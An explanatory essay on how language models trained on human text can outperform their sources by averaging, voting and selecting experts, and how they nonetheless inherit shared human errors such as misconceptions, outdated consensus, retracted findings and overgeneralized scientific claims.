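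Copying helped individual strategies do well in the tournament, but the successful strategies tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone used them. If everyone used a strategy that only copied, payoffs could stay high only because copying errors occasionally introduced new behaviors. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could also spend a round improving a behavior they knew. Improved behaviors had higher payoffs, but spending time on improvement generally did not help a strategy win. Simple copying did well once others had made many improvements.

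### Are language models a cultural technology?

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models depend on human discovery in a similar way. They consider such models a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. The models let people use information that others have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants. Imitation would be pointless without innovation, they argue, and the new knowledge comes from people because they can act on a changing world and revise their ideas when the evidence changes.

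They also expect these technologies to lose information. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, a later statement of the view, makes the same point about language models, arguing that training them for good average performance makes them less accurate in rare situations, and that their output may not show when a situation is rare.

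In the philosophy paper *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) reply to Gopnik's earlier version of the view. They first defend it against the objection that models write new sentences. A program that swaps names at random might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it gets its meaning from the human sentences whose words and structure the program reuses. A harder case for the view is a model that invents a name for something it has just created. Nobody has used the name for that thing before, so its reference cannot come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation of how the name refers is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind.

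Their argument relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behavior well, which many people will not accept. Even if the argument succeeds, naming a new thing is different from finding out what works. A model could be an agent and still depend on people for nearly all its evidence about hiring.

Machines that make discoveries are a more serious problem for the view. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which 1,155 people chose routes through networks of rewards and losses. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points, but people tend to avoid losses and so seldom find it. The experiment showed that machines can discover such strategies, and that people can easily learn them from the machines and pass them on.

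The networks gave exact scores, however. Where a model can test its own attempts, as in mathematics, it does more than transmit what people know. It has few such tests in hiring or military strategy, where Farrell and colleagues seem roughly right that most of what a model knows about what works comes from people who tried it. Even so, the model may judge better than any one of those people. Farrell and colleagues note that the summaries produced by markets and elections go beyond what any participant knows.

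## How an imitator can judge better than its sources

An imitator can be more accurate than the person it copies if it learns the person's method but not their lapses. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this with simple formulas in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He wanted to improve expert judgment where experts seldom learn the outcome. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who judges from a phone call whether the caller will attempt suicide and only occasionally hears what happened.

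Goldberg tested the idea using the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' diagnoses. The formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. Boredom, fatigue and illness lead people to judge the same case differently on different days, but a formula applies the same weights every time.

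The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that the formula could have removed.

### Chess games by weak players

Goldberg's formulas were too simple to reproduce the mistakes a psychologist makes on a bad day. A language model can reproduce them, because its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each mistake matches how often people make it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a generative model can still outperform everyone who produced its training data, which they call transcendence.

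They begin by proving that plain imitation is not enough. Suppose *k* experts are equally likely to answer any question *x*, and expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). The model with the lowest loss gives that answer the probability

*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

If the model draws its answers with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so at least one expert does as well or better.

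The remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program that picks tokens favors the likely ones. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and 15% play each of four different blunders, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 64% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always at τ = 0.1.

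A low temperature works like a vote among the experts. It helps when they agree on good answers but make different mistakes. If 45% of the players made the same mistake, the model would make it nearly every time and do worse in that position than a typical player. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the answers that win the vote score better, on average, than the best expert's. This condition holds for a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random, and for several experts who each know a different part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere.

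The researchers tested the theory on games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion on record for the first ten months of 2023. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received each game only as a string of characters recording the moves, with no rules, view of the board or reward for winning. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

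At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures. For the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature also raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions. This fits the theory, since a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

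The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied least in the games capped at 1500, which fits this explanation, but the comparison covers only three sets of games. All three models were also the same size, and about 1500 may have been the highest rating a network of that size could reach without being shown the board.

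### What averaging removes and what it leaves

When the answer is a number, people can average their estimates instead of voting. In a classic example, the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 on about 800 guesses of the weight of an ox at an English agricultural fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198 (Dietrich and List, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, 2026), although individual guesses were typically much further off.

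How well averaging works depends on how the errors are related. Let *n* judges estimate the same quantity, and let judge *i* be wrong by *b* + *e*ᵢ. The bias *b* is the same for all of them. The noise *e*ᵢ has a mean of zero and a variance of *s*², and the noise of any two judges has a correlation of *r*. The average estimate is then wrong by *b* plus the average of the noise. Because the noise has a mean of zero, the expected squared error is *b*² plus the variance of the average noise. That variance adds up *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², and divides the sum by *n*²:

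[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The expected squared error of the average is therefore

*b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

*A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) gives a general version of this formula and credits it to Ueda and Nakano (1996). If the bias is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the squared errors are as follows.

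| Number of judges | Independent noise (*r* = 0) | Correlated noise (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 13.25 |
| 100 | 4.25 | 11.7 |
| No limit | 4 | 11.5 |

With 100 independent judges, nearly all the remaining error is the shared bias. Correlated noise also remains, but unlike bias, it changes direction from one question to the next, as when economists all rely on a survey that is too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to calculate how many correlated judgments provide as much information as a given number of independent ones. When *r* is 0.3, no number of judges provides more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

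Biases that differ between judges partly cancel when their judgments are averaged. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the squared bias of an average equals the average squared bias of its members minus a term for how much their biases differ. If half the judges score 2 points too high and half score 2 points too low, their average has no bias.

An imitator can remove noise from its sources' judgments, but not a bias they all share. If every judge's estimates are 2 units too high, they look exactly like the estimates unbiased judges would give if the true value were 2 units higher, so a model trained only on them cannot correct the error.

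Beating a typical person is therefore a weak test of a model. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's estimate. A badly biased crowd can easily pass this test. With a bias of 20 instead of 2, a single judge has a squared error of 425 and the average of 100 independent judges has 400.25, which is only slightly better. Davis-Stober and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of sports predictions in which the experimenters had manipulated the available information to make people more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still beat its members.

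Beating the best member of a crowd is harder than beating a typical one. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites experiments in which people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The average of the guesses was off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, while the best individual guesses were off by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%. Some of the best guessers were probably lucky, though, and nobody could have picked them in advance. Luck matters less in chess because a game requires dozens of decisions, so a model that avoids the scattered mistakes of the players it learned from on every move has a better chance of beating them all.

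Voting can even introduce errors that no voter made. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who consider whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, and whether the ocean will be free of ice. The first expert says yes to all three. The second expects the level to be passed but doesn't think this would melt the ice. The third thinks it would but doesn't expect the level to be passed, so both say no to the last question. Each expert is consistent, but the majority holds that the level will be passed, that passing it would melt the ice, and that the ice will remain. A model that gave the most common answer to each question would contradict itself in the same way.

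In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how training treats the two kinds of error by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the possible wrong ones combined.

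When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct solution. When the errors followed consistent false rules, it put 48.8% there, and Krestnikov attributed the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being shorter. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rules supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they supplied 80%. Models that always picked the most likely token solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

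These results fit the formula well, but smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in the main experiment, and even the largest, at about 3 billion parameters, was far smaller than the leading commercial models. The truth also had a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

### Finding the specialist

Sometimes a few people are right and most are wrong. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because they know it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, giving more weight to confident answers does not solve the problem, because people are often as confident when wrong as when right.

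Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. By the same mathematics, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that much work on voting assumes competent voters. However, specialized information may be available only to a few experts.

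A model that imitated the general public at a low temperature would therefore name Philadelphia nearly every time. But a language model imitates people in proportion to how much they write. If 60 people in 100 believe that Philadelphia is the capital, and the other 40 know it is Harrisburg and write about the subject five times as often, then 200 of every 260 statements are correct, and a language model at a low temperature would nearly always answer Harrisburg.

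Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They list it as one of three routes to transcendence, along with skill denoising, which is the removal of scattered errors, and skill generalization, which combines knowledge from different people. For two experts *a* and *b*, they show that selection requires

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*))(*g*ₐ(*x*) − *g*ᵦ(*x*))] > 0

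where *r* is an expert's average score on question *x*, *g* is the probability that a text about *x* comes from that expert, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the expert who writes more about a question must generally be the one who answers it better. If so, the model can outperform both experts even at a temperature of 1, because Zhang and colleagues' proof to the contrary assumed that all experts were equally likely to answer every question.

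Abreu and colleagues tested the routes in a world of fictional people and places, which simulated experts described in short paragraphs. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The right answer could be the most likely one without a majority because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

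In the selection experiment, the facts were divided into 5,000 topics, and each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. An expert whose accuracy on a topic was *s* wrote down each fact about it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never wrote about topics they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote about such topics a fifth as often as about topics they had mastered. The model became more accurate as α rose, and with enough experts it came close to perfect accuracy. The experts' errors again seem to have been random, so the experiment shows that specialization helps, but not that it can overcome a widely shared misconception.

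The condition often fails outside the laboratory. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that the most talkative people may be the least accurate on topics like conspiracy theories and partisan politics. In the paper's formal model, if everyone writes about everything, the imitator learns roughly the average view and does worse than each expert on that expert's own subject. Hiring is probably closer to this case than state capitals are. People who are good at hiring have little way of finding out that they are, so there is no strong reason to expect them to write more about it than others do.

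A model might still learn which writers to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements about whom each name referred to, along with questions and answers about those people. A random string of letters marked each statement. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with another never did. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed those with the reliable string more than those with the unreliable one, although nothing in the new material showed which were true. The effect was small but consistent. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment in which models trained on conflicting sources learned to give the more reliable source's answers.

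In both experiments, however, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other text in the training data. Agreement is a good guide to reliability when the other text depends on the facts. When most of that text shares an error, a source that repeats the error will look more reliable than one that corrects it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given contradictory claims in a prompt also favor sources with higher presumed credibility, and it proposes further training to stop them from being swayed by mere repetition.

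*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find an informed minority without knowing the answer. People give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose people are asked for the capital of Pennsylvania. 60% say Philadelphia and expect 85% to agree, while the 40% who say Harrisburg know Philadelphia is a common mistake and expect 70% to make it. The average prediction is that 79% will say Philadelphia. Only 60% do, so Harrisburg is more common than predicted and the method selects it.

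Ordinary text sometimes contains the same information. Someone who writes that many people mistakenly think Philadelphia is the capital shows that they know both the answer and the error, and a model can learn from such remarks which side is better informed. This works only if some writers know the answer, because nobody will correct a bias that all the writers share.

### Combining what different people know

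Two people might know that three machine parts weigh 10 kilograms together. One of them also knows that the second part weighs 2 kilograms, and the other knows that the third weighs 3. Neither can work out the weight of the first part, but someone who has read what both wrote can see that it is 5. Cunningham gives a formal version of this argument and calls the process interpolation. A model that interpolates can answer a question that no individual could, which is a stricter standard than beating the best person overall.

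Abreu and colleagues tested this route, skill generalization, with questions that required two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know who composed a song and another where that composer was born. The route requires the facts to share a structure that the model can learn, so that combining them is simpler than memorizing every answer. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of combinations that individual experts knew. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most frequent answer of the right type. More varied phrasing raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

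The model did much better, scoring over 60%, when it could write down the intermediate step. Once it had named the composer, it only had to recall where that person was born, which one of the experts knew. Writing out the reasoning turns a problem of generalization into two problems of selection. Combining knowledge still does not protect against shared errors, because if the experts are wrong about the composer, the model will recall the wrong person's birthplace.

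Many people can also recognize good work that they could not produce, such as a persuasive paragraph. Cunningham points out that a model that has learned their judgments can search for the text they would rate highest. In one experiment, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written summaries 70% of the time, although Cunningham notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for the same qualities as the raters. In this case the model writes better than people, but only by the standard of their own judgment, including its biases.

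Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, and Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Imitation might still lead to discoveries, because text can be harder to predict than to write. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical AI trained on text from before 1601 to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. The AI would predict the journal better if it discovered the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never did.

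Such a model's answer could depend on the prompt. Cunningham suggests that if someone asked where Venus would be on June 16, the model would answer as the astronomers of the time would have. If it had to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might use the pattern they had missed. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this, and *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* notes that language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. To find such patterns, a model also needs text that records what happened. Brahe wrote down where Mars was, but an interviewer's notes mostly record what the interviewer thought of the applicant.

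## Errors copied from fields without decisive feedback

An interviewer who believes that a firm handshake predicts good work will write notes on every applicant that reflect this belief. A language model that predicts such notes well will also learn the belief, and if most interviewers share it, averaging their judgments will not remove it. This is an inherited error, a mistake the model learned from human text rather than one caused by failing to learn that text.

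Such errors get into text in at least four ways. People repeat misconceptions that any reference work would correct. Experts agree on a claim and write about it for decades before it turns out to be wrong. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so a collection of accurate papers can still give a false picture. And writers get into the habit of claiming more than their evidence supports.

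Researchers can measure these errors only where somebody has since found the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, psychology, history and general knowledge. The same errors may be just as common in hiring, but nobody has a list of correct hiring decisions to check against.

### Misconceptions that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

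Lin and colleagues scored an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so "No comment" counted as truthful. The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, although they did better on most other tests. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues' explanation was that a larger model fits its training text more closely, so it learns the false beliefs in that text, such as the superstition about mirrors, as well as the facts. Their choice of questions may have exaggerated the effect, because they discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. They kept 437 questions and added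 380 that they had not tried on the model. But GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use to choose questions, showed the same trend.

These results describe the models of 2021. Models released soon afterwards did better but still fell well short of the person. The questions and their reference answers have been public since then and are probably in the training text of newer models, so a high score today may show only that a model was trained on those answers.

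### A consensus seen from the inside

An expert consensus may have very few published critics until new evidence arrives, unlike a superstition about mirrors, which has many. A modern model learns about both the consensus and the new evidence. To study a consensus without that hindsight, several groups have trained models only on text from before a given date.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Neither answer is necessarily a failure of learning, since people in 1930 could have written the same.

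*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well historical language models predict descriptions of events from before and after their training cutoffs. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text dated 1700 to 1913. The test used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025, and measured each model's surprise at the descriptions as loss per byte. Measuring per byte instead of per token allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. Surprise began to rise around each historical model's cutoff date and reached a higher level afterwards, while for a modern Llama model it stayed flat. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times* and found a particularly marked increase for the 1950s and 1960s.

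Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare the problem to that of a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the war that followed. Role-play may also produce a caricature of the period. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers wanted a list of false statements that Charles Darwin would have believed in about 1882. Their instructions for writing the list gave phlogiston as an example, although most chemists had abandoned the theory before Darwin was born.

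Göttlich and colleagues, who trained a family of historical models called Ranke-4B, report that models limited to period text reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably. But these are the beliefs of people whose writing survived. Göttlich and colleagues relay the warning that archives survive unevenly and that some languages and countries dominate the digitized record. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from books in Harvard Library's collections.

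Later knowledge also enters the training data by accident. Talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936. TypewriterLM contained knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because its source listed some long-running periodicals under the year they began.

It is not yet clear whether a model could reason its way out of the consensus it learned. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Experiments so far are much more modest. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters that learned only from text in which the Sun goes round the Earth. It occasionally produced statements about the Earth moving, but never a coherent alternative, and further training on geocentric astronomy made such statements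 rarer. Models this small write unstable text, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encoded a message into one that decoded it.

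### Corrections that leave the error in place

When a journal retracts a paper, copies of it often stay in circulation, and so do the articles that cited it. The correction may be a single short notice.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, early enough that the models' training data could have mentioned the retractions. Given the title and abstract, the models still described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the full text of articles in good standing, they reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

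The models tended to recognize the same papers. All three identified the same 14 retractions, whereas independent answers would have produced fewer than one such case. Some retractions had evidently affected the training text or the models. But even when the models identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Google's Gemma 3, for example, gave fabricated data as a journal's reason for retracting a paper on superconductivity, while the official notice cited concerns about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

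The models could not make up for this by spotting bad science on their own, because they reported errors too often to pick out the papers that deserve retraction. When Thelwall asked them whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors, they flagged most articles in every journal tested, and Gemma 3 flagged at least 96%.

Retracted claims can also remain in a model after attempts to remove them. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024 and that appear in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They wrote questions about each claim in several formats and divided the questions into two sets, one for training a model to stop giving the retracted answers and one for testing it afterwards. If the model had lost the claim, it should no longer give the retracted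 answers in either set.

An open model called OLMo initially gave the retracted answer to 88% of the questions in the first set and 85% in the second. Paul and colleagues kept only questions that OLMo answered consistently, so these figures do not show how often models accept retracted claims in general. One kind of training on the first set lowered the figure to 45% there but only to 78% in the second. Training on the second set carried over better, lowering the first set's figure from 88% to 55%. A different method made a Llama model fail on most questions in both sets, but also lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge from 65% to 51%. None of these methods removed the claims cleanly. Making a model forget a claim is also a poor remedy for a reader who has the paper and needs to know that the journal has withdrawn it.

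Some false claims never had any support to withdraw. Paul and colleagues mention "Bixonimania", an invented disease that models have treated as real.

Corrections are easier to study in medicine, where successive versions of a guideline can be compared. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes in clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each response recognized the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the change.

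Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults with some disease, and now recommends it only for those with healthy kidneys. A response that says to use the drug more selectively reflects the change but omits the kidney requirement, which a physician needs to know. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
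|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Two physicians checked 300 responses and found a similar gap. They considered 144 of the responses incomplete and judged 61 of those 144 to be clinically wrong.

Zeng and colleagues analyzed the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, in more detail. Common errors were leaving out a condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation, making only part of the change and applying it to the wrong patients. Only 5.9% of responses kept outdated guidance, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new versions. The model kept outdated guidance most often when the new guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%), and least often when the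 recommendation was entirely new (3.0%).

Most of these failures were therefore incomplete answers, not repetitions of the old consensus. When the model did repeat outdated guidance, it may have copied it from the prompt, which contained the old recommendation, rather than from its training. The results are much better evidence of how well models apply a correction they are given than of which version of the guidance they learned.

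### What journals choose to print

Successful experiments are published more often than failed ones, which exaggerates the effects reported in the literature, and simulated experiments offer some evidence that models learn this exaggeration. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who replaced the participants in dozens of psychology experiments with GPT-4. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects. The simulated effects were often larger than those in people, and some were statistically significant where the original study had found no significant effect.

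Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would simulated participants who answer too much alike. Psychologists usually measure the size of an effect as

*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation of the answers

Exaggerated effects alone are weak evidence that a model has copied the bias of the journals, because effect sizes also grow when answers vary less. If two groups differ by half a point on a rating scale and the standard deviation is 1 point, the effect size is 0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the same difference gives an effect size of 5. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found such inflation when they ran models at low temperatures. Twelve effects exceeded 4, and the largest reached 21.6, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.

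Published findings that failed to replicate make a better test. A model that had simply absorbed the literature should reproduce them as readily as sound findings. Saynova and colleagues used 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known studies, mostly with larger samples. Nine had replicated and five had not. In one that replicated, people were more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a $30 item than on a $250 item. They generated 1,000 simulated responses for each experiment and checked whether the responses showed the original effect.

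The models reproduced few of the failed findings. Mistral 7B, at a temperature of 1, reproduced five of the seven findings that held up and for which it gave usable answers, and one of the four that failed. GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.5, reproduced four of seven that held up and one of three that failed. But at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o reproduced only two of six that held up and three of four that failed, so the pattern is fragile with this few experiments. Saynova and colleagues also counted an effect as absent when the answers varied too little to calculate it, which makes a model appear to reject more findings than it does.

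If larger tests confirm the pattern, it may be because models were trained on far more ordinary writing about how people shop and choose than psychology papers about it. A simulated shopper would then behave as the ordinary writing describes. Models have no such alternative source on the side effects of a rare drug, because the published trials may be nearly all that anyone has written about them.

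### Claims broader than the evidence

A clinical trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary of the trial, the model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a general claim about safety.

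The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for conclusions about whole categories of people or things instead of the people studied, findings changed from the past tense to the present, and recommendations to act. Any of these can be justified, so they counted a summary as an overgeneralization only when it went further than its source. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, contained at least one such broad conclusion.

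| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, forbidding inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly.

Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier findings that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralize too, so the habit is present in the training text. But they also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles, while the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Press officers might have done worse than these experts, but the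 models did not simply write as careful human summarizers do.

Post-training may have strengthened the tendency to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones, which would teach a model to drop qualifications. Most of the newer models they tested overgeneralized more than the older ones, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

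Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. As with the chess models, a low temperature removes only scattered mistakes. Much of the overgeneralizing therefore seems to have come from less likely word choices, which is not what one would expect if nearly every writer shared the bias.

### Telling inherited errors from other mistakes

A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify the source of the error. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. People seldom write that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, so a model that fitted human text better would be less likely to make this mistake. It would also be more likely to repeat the superstition about mirrors. One way to identify an inherited error is therefore to check whether people commonly write it in that context and whether it becomes more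 frequent as base models get better at prediction.

The wording of a question can also mislead a model. Lin and colleagues tested for this by writing questions with the same form as their originals but not based on a misconception. Larger models did better on these new questions, so the form of the questions could not explain why they did worse on the originals.

Luo and colleagues showed how much a question's wording can affect a model's accuracy. They took test questions that ask for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, such as cooking or fishing, and had them rewritten in the prose style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, although what each model had learned about these activities had not changed.

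A historical model may also make errors because software transcribed its training text incorrectly. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

The most direct test is to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved its lead. They suspect that poor transcription and differences in subject matter explain much of the remaining gap.

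Comparing a finished model with its own base model can help detect faults introduced by post-training. After reinforcement learning, an early version of talkie produced "listicles", the numbered lists of online journalism. Its base model had learned from books and newspapers published before 1931, but a modern Claude model scored its answers in post-training. The same comparison would help with overgeneralized summaries. If a base model continued a series of careful expert summaries with another careful one, and the finished model did not, the fault would lie mainly in post-training.

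### Whether a model knows better than it answers

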